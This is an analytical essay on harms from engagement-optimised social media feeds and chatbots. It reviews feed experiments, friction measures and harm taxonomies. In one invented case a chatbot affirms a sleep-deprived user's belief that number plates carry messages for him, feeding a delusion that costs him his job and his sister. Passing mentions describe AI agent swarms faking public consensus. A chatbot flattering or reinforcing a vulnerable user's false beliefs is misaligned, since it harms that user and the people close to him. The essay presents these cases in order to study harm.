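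*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that social media contributed to the wider panic. Banks discussed heavily on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their stock-market value during it, even after the researchers allowed for each bank's bond losses and uninsured deposits. This helps to rule out the possibility that Twitter users were simply talking about the weakest banks. During the run, share prices also fell almost immediately after negative tweets.

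A bank's share price can fall sharply without a run on its deposits. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used payments between banks to identify runs on 22 banks, fewer than the number whose shares fell sharply, and found that large institutional depositors were mainly responsible. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers also had investors in common, who could warn them by phone or email. Social media probably made the panic spread faster and wider, but the evidence does not show that the bank would have survived without it.

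### What AI adds

AI makes it easy to produce plausible text, images and audio, but checking them often still requires human attention. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that this imbalance could overwhelm public bodies as well as fact-checkers. The effort of writing an objection or an appeal used to keep the number low enough for officials to read. Even without AI, activists sent so many requests for public records after the 2020 American election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections.

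Suppose an office can read 120 submissions a day and receives 100. If chatbots help more people write and it starts receiving 150, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 100 working days, the office has 3,000 unread submissions, which would take 25 days to read, and the delay is still growing. This could happen even if every submission were sincere and accurate and every writer had acted sensibly. The office could use AI to sort the submissions, but sorting errors would then affect who was heard. It could also introduce fees or more complicated forms, but these would disadvantage people with less money or time.

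This part of the argument is largely a forecast, since the draft offers examples and reasoning but no measurement of how much AI has slowed public bodies. Community Notes provides some data on a system where AI writes notes and people rate them. X limits how many notes each AI writer can propose based on its record, so a writer with a 10% success rate can propose 50 a day and one with a 20% rate can propose 500. X's own writer also deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. As a result, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes but used only 22% of the raters' effort. Public bodies would find this hard to copy because they often have a legal duty to consider every submission.

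Automated accounts can add to the volume too. Szymielewicz's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* reports that when Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, a monitoring group counted 200 to 300 posts a minute spreading the Russian account of events. It attributes the campaign to bots and fake accounts. The count doesn't show how many people the posts persuaded. In Vosoughi and colleagues' older data, bots spread true and false news at similar rates, so people's own choices accounted for the difference in how the two spread.

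In an opinion article, *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, Rickli and Knappe warn that coordinated "swarms" of AI agents could create a false appearance of public agreement. They cite a simulation in which 500 agents organised themselves to promote a political candidate. The simulation shows that such agents can coordinate, but real voters might not respond as Rickli and Knappe fear.

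### Testing friction

In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an unopened article whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. Before that year's American election, it also encouraged anyone who pressed the retweet button to add a comment. Sharing fell by 20%, but many of the additional comments showed little thought, and 45% were single-word expressions of agreement. Twitter soon dropped the change.

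WhatsApp limits forwarding instead. In April 2020 it restricted messages that people had already forwarded many times to one chat at a time. It reported a 70% fall in such messages, but it cannot read them, so it does not know how many were false. De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) had simulated an earlier, looser limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* and found that it delayed the spread considerably but did not stop highly infectious content. Likewise, in the example, a rumour with an r of 1.2 grows more slowly than one with 1.5 but still grows.

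Facebook took stronger action around the 2020 election, when it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures. They included showing fewer posts likely to contain hate speech or incite violence, and demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud. Szymielewicz complains that outsiders still know very little about what the company changed or what effect each measure had. Facebook made these decisions alone in 2020, but the EU has since given itself some powers to require platforms to act in a crisis.

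González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation spread sharply less on Facebook during the periods of strictest moderation around the election. Other political content also spread less, but the fall was smaller. The timing suggests that the measures worked, but the study had no comparison group, and Facebook changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which measures mattered.

The main objection to friction is that it also slows true and urgent news. In the example, the same limit would reduce the number of people passing on a genuine evacuation warning from 387 to 48. A prompt is less of an obstacle than a forwarding limit, because someone who is sure that a warning is real can dismiss the prompt in a second but can't override the limit. Friction also hinders a witness with 50 followers, who depends on other people to share a video of a flood, more than an emergency service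 that can reach a million followers directly. A platform could exempt urgent posts from its limits, but it would have to decide which ones were genuine before anyone had checked them.

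## What experiments on social media feeds show about harm

Much of the research on whether social media feeds cause harm is correlational. It finds, for example, that heavy users of social media are less happy than other people, or that people with partisan feeds are more hostile to their opponents. Researchers have also run randomised experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, which give better evidence of the feeds' effects.

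### What correlation leaves open

Adolescents with a mental health condition spend on average 50 minutes a day more on social media than others, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. Social media may have made some of them ill, but a depressed teenager may also scroll because going out feels too hard, and trouble at home could cause both the depression and the scrolling. Political research has the same difficulty separating cause from effect. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) note in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that people with extreme views are more likely to choose sources that agree with them. Partisan people would therefore have partisan feeds even if the feeds changed nobody's mind.

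An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing whose feeds to change. But it measures only the average effect of one change on the participants during the weeks they take part, while nearly everyone else's feed stays the same.

Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.05 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

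### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta researchers ran a large set of experiments around the 2020 American election. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, an independent academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

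Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. A second experiment removed reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Each change lasted about three months.

| Change | Participants | Effect on what people saw on Facebook |
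|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Almost half of uncivil content gone, but over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources |
| No reshared posts | 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 36% of content from like-minded sources, compared with 54% in the control group |

None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party) or on the other political attitudes measured. The chronological-feed experiment was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment on like-minded sources was less precise, but Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their measures. *The Effects of Political Advertising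 on Facebook and Instagram* describes a further experiment, which removed political advertisements for six weeks and found no detectable effect on attitudes or turnout.

Chronological feeds made people spend much less time on both platforms. Removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news, because more of those posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

### The dispute over emergency measures

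Facebook introduced many of its 63 "break-glass" measures while these experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the control group in the chronological-feed experiment therefore did not have Facebook's normal ranking. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% after the election.

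By a rough calculation, if the emergency measures caused all of that fall and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's normal ranking would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, instead of 41% less. But the measures covered only part of the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge of election rumours may have affected their estimate.

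The objection means that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, so it may understate how the ordinary version affects people's attitudes. The random assignment is still valid, since both groups lived through the same election. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said that it had been forthcoming.

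### Demoting hostile posts on X

Putting posts in date order changes many things about a feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved only one kind of post. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 American X users who identified with a party and gave them a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

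The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more to other people's, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a change of this size equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

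The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of demoting hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Demotion also made people about five points less angry on a 100-point scale while they were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so not many of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

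This is good evidence that the posts in a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence against ranking by engagement, because the researchers chose which posts to move, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder political ones. Political posts did get more engagement than other posts, so a system that favours engagement may promote hostile political posts along with milder ones. Demoting the hostile posts had no detectable effect on how much people used X, although Piccardi and colleagues note that a larger study might find a small one.

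### Switching X's own ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested the ranking that X actually used. In the summer of 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 American users to keep to either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between users told to switch feeds and users told to stay on the feed they already had.

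| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects of switching on were statistically significant. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, party loyalty or wellbeing.

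The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. The researchers found that, in chronological order, these users' feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turn the ranking off still follow those accounts, so much of its influence remains.

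The "switched on" results come from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had previously chosen to avoid the ranked feed. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the results, but these users may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Whether it counts as harm is partly a political judgement. The more general worry, which would apply equally to a shift to the left, is that a ranking system changed people's opinions without their asking for it.

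### Why the results differ

Only one of the Facebook experiments replaced the ranked feed, and its participants were already used to that feed. Removing the ranking had no political effect in that experiment or on X, so the results of the two projects agree more than their headlines suggest. Gauthier and colleagues call for experiments that switch the ranking on at other platforms.

The platforms also differed in how much political content people saw. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, compared with an average of 32% for participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which required them to have some political content in their feeds. Reordering a feed is less likely to affect someone's politics when little of its content is political.

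The two X experiments had different results for affective polarisation, probably because they changed the feed by very different amounts. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen. The earlier audit of Twitter suggests that switching to a chronological feed removes far fewer, perhaps a quarter.

Some of the disagreement may only reflect the limits of measurement. The experiment on like-minded sources ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, the size of the overall shift on X, so it could have missed a slightly smaller effect. Opinions about a current investigation or war are also probably easier to change in a few weeks than feelings about a party that someone has opposed for decades.

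### Paying people to leave

Another way to study harm is to pay people to stop using a platform. As part of the 2020 project, researchers offered some users $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and a control group $25 to stay off for one week. The Facebook experiment had 19,857 participants and the Instagram one had 15,585.

Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, as measured by questions about happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement from leaving Instagram was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations in each experiment, which was not significant either. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook also reduced people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations.

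Other experiments have produced similar figures for wellbeing. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a trial during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its result with earlier ones. On average, leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, an effect that is small but fairly well established. The main doubt is that people know when they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do.

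Asking people to cut down has been less successful. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers told young adults to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Mental health did not improve among the more than 870 participants, but most of those given a limit exceeded it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that telling people to cut down does not work, but they reveal little about whether keeping to an hour a day would help.

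Participants who exceed a researcher's limit may not have cared much about it, so exceeding it doesn't prove that they lack self-control. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested self-control more directly by paying some Americans to use social media less and letting others set their own limits. Those who were paid still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. People also chose to restrict their own future use, as the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model might. Using their own model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

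### Users who would prefer no platform

A person may stay on an app that they would rather nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks while other students stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When then asked about a deactivation that would include most students at their university, the students were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to make it happen.

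The first pair of figures makes the apps look valuable, but the second suggests that much of that value lay in not being the only one left out. The participants were students, and parents who use Instagram to share photographs with grandparents might answer differently. Still, the finding weakens the argument that people must benefit from a platform because they keep using it.

### The dispute over adolescents

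The argument about harm is fiercest over teenagers. One group of psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, blames smartphones for worsening mental health among young people. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) reports that many other specialists disagree, saying that study results are mixed and that what young people do online matters more than how long they spend there. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) calls the research behind the alarm "shaky, often contradictory".

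The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026) puts the sceptical case most strongly, arguing in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* that time on social media predicts "basically zero" about young people's mental health after adjusting for neuroticism, family and school. Adjusting for neuroticism makes sense if neurotic teenagers use social media more, because the apps would otherwise look worse than they are. But if the apps make teenagers more neurotic, the adjustment will hide some of the harm.

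Lerman describes a plausible way that social media could harm users. She argues that pictures of idealised bodies hold the attention of people who envy them, so a system that optimises for engagement will show them more such pictures. Repeated comparison may then make these people less satisfied with their own bodies. She cites evidence that short-video apps show more extreme dieting content to users at risk of eating disorders, but accepts that researchers still debate the causal effect on mental health.

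A study that followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years offers some support to both sides. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports that compulsive use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but that anxiety showed no similar cycle. Unlike a single survey, following the same people shows which change came first, but it does not rule out a third cause, such as bullying that begins one year and affects both sleep and phone use the next.

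Studies of social media breaks need the same caution. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 people aged about 18 to 24 chose to give up social media for a week. Their anxiety symptoms fell by 16.1% and their depression symptoms by 24.8%, or about 0.4 standard deviations each. These drops are several times the effect in the randomised Facebook experiments. The participants' youth may explain some of the gap, but so may the lack of a randomised control group, which critics quoted by The Star saw as the study's main weakness. People often decide to take a break when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better a week later anyway.

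Good trials with teenagers are only now starting to appear. *Innovations in Practice* describes a 21-day break from smartphones and social media for 82 British adolescents, a pilot to find out whether such a trial would be acceptable. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) presents interviews, commissioned by the British government, with teenagers who had tried restrictions such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. Interviews can show how teenagers cope with a limit, but not how much it improves their mental health.

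Two larger British trials randomise groups of pupils. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* describes the first, which will test time limits and curfews on pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, with anxiety as its main outcome. It received ethical approval in May 2026. The second assigns whole schools to an app that rewards pupils for spending less time on social media, and its final survey was due in February 2026, according to ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use*. Randomising groups matters because a pupil who leaves a group chat alone may miss social events planned there, but classmates who leave together can still arrange them another way.

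### How much small averages prove

The sceptics' case rests both on small average effects and on the fact that most people see little of the worst material. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a small share of users accounted for much of the exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Cutting this exposure by about 70% for several months had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources. Only about a fifth of Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

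People also seek out what feeds give them. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, participants who saw fewer like-minded posts engaged with a higher proportion of the ones that remained. Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok. Affective polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before Facebook existed. From 1996 to 2012, political polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and it has not risen consistently across other countries with the same platforms.

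A small average effect can still include serious harm to a minority. Suppose an app worsened the mental health of one user in twenty by half a standard deviation and did nothing to the rest. The average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, small enough to dismiss. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so one in twenty would be more than 11 million people.

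That minority is hard to find. In the Instagram experiment, women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving, improving by 0.111 standard deviations, but leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users. A researcher who compares enough groups will also find some large differences by chance. A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* looked at young adults who used social media heavily and already had symptoms such as anxiety or depression. *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) presents the result as a benefit of cutting down. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) more cautiously calls it an association, since people may have used their phones less because they were recovering.

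Harm may also accumulate too slowly for an experiment to detect. American affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, an average of less than 0.01 every three months. A three-month experiment that can only detect changes of 0.03 or more would miss that rise even if feeds had caused all of it. The lasting changes in whom people followed on X show one way small effects could build up. Other effects may fade, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment seems to have done. If ranked feeds had done a lot of harm, three months away from them might have undone some of it, so the lack of any visible improvement is weak evidence against a large effect.

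The hardest effects to measure are collective. Suppose a pupil rates her social life at 6 out of 10 when everyone uses an app, 5 if she alone leaves, and 7 if the whole school does. An experiment that removes individual pupils will find that leaving lowers their rating by a point, although they would all gain a point by leaving together. Something similar may happen in politics. People with chronological feeds in 2020 still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked, and they still voted for politicians who wrote posts to suit the ranking. Collective effects could also be good, such as hearing the news from a friend who read it on Facebook. Experiments that randomise individuals cannot measure either kind, so they give no grounds for assuming that the missing effects are large.

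### Ranking the claims

From the strongest evidence to the weakest:

1. Ranking changes what people see and keeps them on the platform longer. Large randomised experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X support this.
2. Leaving Facebook for a few weeks makes people slightly happier on average. Several randomised experiments agree, although participants knew that they had left.
3. Hostile political posts make people angrier while they scroll and a little colder towards their opponents. One well-designed experiment found this, with wide margins of error.
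4. X's ranking moved some users' opinions to the right in 2023. This also rests on one experiment, and on the minority who had been avoiding the ranked feed.
5. Social media seriously harms a vulnerable minority of teenagers. This is plausible, but most of the evidence is correlational.
6. Feeds are a main cause of national polarisation or of the rise in teenage mental illness. No experiment so far could confirm or exclude this, and the long history of American polarisation counts against the first half of it.

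## A classification of the harms

A system tuned for engagement can contribute to harms that nobody intended, as varied as a bank run, a lost friendship and a bad mood after an evening of scrolling. These harms can be sorted by their source, by who bears them and by how they develop over time. Knowing the source helps identify what a company would have to change, knowing who bears the harm shows who has reason to complain, and knowing how it develops helps estimate how long a study must run to detect it.

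### Three axes

Each entry in the classification is one harm to one kind of bearer, so a single incident may need several entries. To find the source, ask these questions in order and stop at the first "no":

1. Would the harm have happened if the material had spread slowly enough for people to check it and respond? If not, the source is speed of spread.
2. Would it have happened if the system had treated the person as a new user for every item or reply? If not, the source is a personal loop.
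3. Would it have happened if the system had chosen what everyone affected would value on reflection, instead of what earned engagement or approval? If not, the source is the objective.

The question about the objective comes last because the objective contributes to most of these harms, so asking it first would put nearly all of them in one category. The question refers to everyone affected because a reader may be happy to see opponents insulted, even on reflection.

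The bearer of a harm is the user if the harm falls on the person using the feed or chatbot, even if a million users suffer in the same way. The bearer is another person if the harm falls on someone else whom an investigator could in principle name. The bearer is the public if the harm damages something people share, such as a fair election, so that the total loss is greater than the sum of what individuals suffered.

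The time axis classifies harms by how they arise, not by how long an injury lasts. A harm is a lasting change if new harm would continue after the exposure ended because a person or institution now behaves differently. Otherwise, it counts as one exposure if a single post or reply was enough to cause it, however many people saw it, and as accumulation if it took many posts or replies. A broken arm from a riot can therefore count as one exposure, however long it takes to heal.

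| Source and bearer | One exposure | Accumulation | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, user | A hostile post at the top of the feed leaves a reader angry | Moreish videos use up evenings the user wanted for something else | The habit of checking the phone survives after the user deletes the app |
| Objective, another person | After one flattering reply, a user refuses to apologise to a friend | A parent scrolls through every meal, and a child gets less attention | A user who is used to constant agreement drops a frank friend |
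| Objective, public | – | Insults crowd serious argument out of many feeds before an election | Politicians learn to campaign by insult and carry on after the ranking changes |
| Personal loop, user | – | Betting videos fill the feed of someone trying to give up gambling | A user loses interest in old hobbies, even after resetting the feed |
| Personal loop, another person | – | A man's nightly chats keep renewing his jealousy, and his partner suffers for it | A user who has come to believe a conspiracy theory stays estranged from a brother |
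| Personal loop, public | – | Neighbours see such different news that they cannot discuss a local vote | Groups of voters end up with no source they all trust |
| Speed, user | A reader tries a viral fake cure and falls ill | A week of unchecked rumours about a virus keeps a user awake | A user who missed the correction goes on avoiding a safe medicine |
| Speed, another person | Strangers threaten a man whom a post wrongly calls a thief | A run of false reports empties a restaurant | Employers go on rejecting the man after the correction |
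| Speed, public | News of a loss empties a bank within a day | Appeals reach an office faster than officials can read them | After repeated false alarms, residents ignore a real flood warning |

A feedback loop needs at least two rounds, so it cannot do harm in one exposure. The remaining gap is in the row for the objective and the public. A single post usually harms the public only if it reaches many people before anyone can respond, in which case the source of the harm is speed rather than the objective. The evidence for the harms in the table varies widely. For example, experiments support the harm to the angry reader, while the harm to voters with no trusted source in common is mostly a fear so far.

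### Sorting three invented cases

Ella, 14, watches all of a video about a diet. The app shows her more like it, and she watches those too. After three weeks, 120 of the 200 videos she sees each day are about dieting. She begins to skip lunch. In the summer she stops using the app but keeps skipping lunch.

Slower spread would not have helped Ella, since many of the videos were months old. If the app had treated her as a new user each time she opened it, she would have seen only a few of them, so the source of the harm is a personal loop. The user bears the harm. It is a lasting change because she still skips lunch without the app. If she had started eating normally once the videos stopped, the harm would have been accumulation.

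Removing the worst videos might not change this result. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a system that never recommends harmful content, although users can find it elsewhere. The system can still make them more likely to do so by changing what they want. If Ella's app had shown her only harmless fitness videos and she had then searched another site for starvation diets, the loop would still be the source of the harm.

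Daniel has been sleeping badly. He asks a chatbot whether the number plates of passing cars contain messages for him, and it replies that he may have noticed something real. Over two weeks he sends it 600 messages, becomes certain that the plates do contain messages for him, leaves his job and stops speaking to his sister, who thinks he is ill. He still believes this after he closes his account.

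To answer the second question, an investigator could paste one of Daniel's later messages into a new conversation with no memory of him. If the chatbot then suggests seeing a doctor, the earlier exchanges led it to agree with him, so the source is a personal loop. If it agrees with him just as readily, the source is the objective, because the chatbot would probably say the same to anyone. In the first case, Daniel and his sister each get an entry, and both harms are lasting changes. The speed of spread doesn't affect the classification here.

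At six one evening, a resident of a small town posts, mistakenly, that a man from the local hostel has stabbed a child. By eight, 9,000 people have seen the post, and a crowd has broken the hostel's windows and injured two of its residents. At ten, the police announce that there was no stabbing.

The source of the harm is speed, because if the post had taken a day to reach those 9,000 people, the police statement would have come first and probably kept most of them at home. The injuries to the two residents count as harm to another person from one exposure, and the breakdown of public order counts as harm to the public from one exposure. If the townspeople stop believing the police after that night, the public also suffers a lasting change.

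Two readers could still disagree about whether the crowd would have listened to the police. If it would have ignored them, slower spread would not have prevented the riot, and the readers would have to move on to the next question. The definitions narrow the disagreement to a question of fact but cannot settle it.

### Lerman's three mechanisms

Lerman's framework sorts harms by cause. She uses the term "functional misalignment" for the mismatch between what systems optimise and what people want, and attributes it to three mechanisms. First, systems learn mainly from quick, emotional reactions. Second, feedback loops turn small early differences into large ones. Third, the results combine across millions of users into collective effects such as polarisation.

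The framework is useful because it gives apparently separate problems a common cause. Lerman traces the appeal of idealised bodies, and the envy they provoke, to an evolved tendency to copy people of high status, which once helped people learn useful skills. Political feeds provoke anger at opponents instead of envy. Lerman concludes that publishing the ranking rules would not be enough, since someone who knows that a feed exploits envy can still feel envious.

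Lerman's mechanisms only partly match the sources defined above. Her examples of feedback loops include the MusicLab song experiment, which had no personalisation. "Collective effects" describes the scale of a result more than its cause. It would cover both the hostel riot and a slow rise in polarisation, although a forwarding limit might prevent the riot and do little about polarisation. She also treats misinformation and organised manipulation more as symptoms of existing hostility than as root causes. That may be true of a riot in a divided town, but a bank run can happen without any hostility.

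She also argues that designers cannot protect stable preferences by adding terms to an engagement objective, and that society must limit optimisation itself. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, however, adding such terms largely prevented the shift in tastes.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) also sorts harms by mechanism, listing persuasion and manipulation, feedback loops, and cognitive offloading, which means letting AI do one's thinking. The three axes miss some harms from offloading. A student who gets sound answers from a chatbot may forget how to work them out, even if the chatbot has no memory of the student and the student, on reflection, wanted the answers.

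### Sorting by the kind of damage

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five types of harm:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping
- allocative harms, such as unfair access to jobs or money
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harms, which include damage to a person's health or sense of control
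- social system harms, such as the spread of misinformation

Most harms from engagement optimisation belong to the last two types. The hostel rumour is a social system harm whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Ella's case is an interpersonal harm, even though no other person need be involved. It fits two of the sub-types, loss of agency (which includes feeds that promote an interest in disordered eating) and diminished health.

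This scheme captures inequality, which the three axes do not. For example, software that cuts advertising income from videos containing certain words can cost gay and transgender creators more than other creators. The three axes would record that a creator lost money but not that the losses fell mainly on one group. However, the five types include little about causes, so a company cannot use them to work out what to change. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) starts from the five types but divides research on recommendation systems more simply, into societal and individual harms.

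Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider only damage to a society's ability to form shared judgements and act on them through accountable institutions. Three of their seven kinds of failure overlap with the harms in the table: chatbots that harden beliefs, content that takes far more work to check than to produce, and offices that receive more submissions than they can read. Others, such as the concentration of economic power, have different causes. Their scheme doesn't cover Ella's case, and it would cover Daniel's only if there were enough people like him to affect public debate.

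### Intent, accident and structure

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines 65 existing classifications into a database of 1,612 risks, maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It labels 34% of the risks intentional and 35% unintentional, and puts the other 31% in a residual category because the sources did not make the intent clear. These percentages reflect how the sources describe risks, not how often harm occurs.

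The repository classifies a risk as intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal". A company that expects and accepts a harmful side effect would therefore count as causing it intentionally, even though the harm was not its aim. This is much broader than the usual meaning of intent, and readers who overlook the difference will classify the same case differently.

The repository also separates risks that arise before a system's release from those that arise afterwards, but nearly all engagement harms arise afterwards. One of its 24 subject categories, pollution of the information ecosystem, contains only 1% of the risks. The hostel rumour would not fit this category, which describes personalised, AI-generated misinformation, because a person wrote the rumour. It would fit a separate category for false information, which includes falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

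Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to dividing all risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. A feed that promotes angry comments as its designers specified fits neither category. They add a third category, structure, for technology that changes people's incentives so that even careful and well-meaning people do harm. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

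The test for a structural risk is whether the danger would remain if one person or organisation had behaved differently. The answer for a feed is mixed. A company that stopped rewarding angry comments would reduce the harm on its own platform, but some of its users might move to a competitor that still rewarded them. The category is useful because it draws attention to competition and incentives as well as to the mistake that immediately preceded the harm. However, it is so broad that all three cases could fit into it.

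### Who suffers, and when

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour, each person it misidentifies suffers individual harm, and the sum of those harms is collective harm. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm. The "public" value on the bearer axis is based on the same idea.

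Smuha counts only wrongful setbacks as harms, so readers have to decide whether anyone is to blame before they can classify a case. The three categories also don't separate users from bystanders, although the difference can matter a great deal, since Daniel chose to use the chatbot and his sister did not.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the three axes. It sorts emotional harms by what the system does, who suffers and how long the harm takes to develop, and it gives third parties a separate category. It also describes why a lasting change is difficult to detect. People notice what they care about, so a person whose feelings have gradually changed may not notice what they have stopped caring about. Asking Ella whether the app changed her might therefore reveal very little. The scheme covers only harms that work through emotion, so it excludes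 cases such as an office with too many appeals to read.

Which harms companies report also depends on who suffers them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of social system harms. The paper's explanation is that a failure harms the company directly, while a social harm affects everyone and leaves no single victim who can hold the company to account. The social category includes deliberate propaganda, so the 2% figure covers both intended and unintended harm.

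The same study provides some evidence that different readers can consistently sort harms by who suffers them. Two language models given the same written definitions largely agreed on who had suffered in each incident, with scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Deliberate lies and mixed causes

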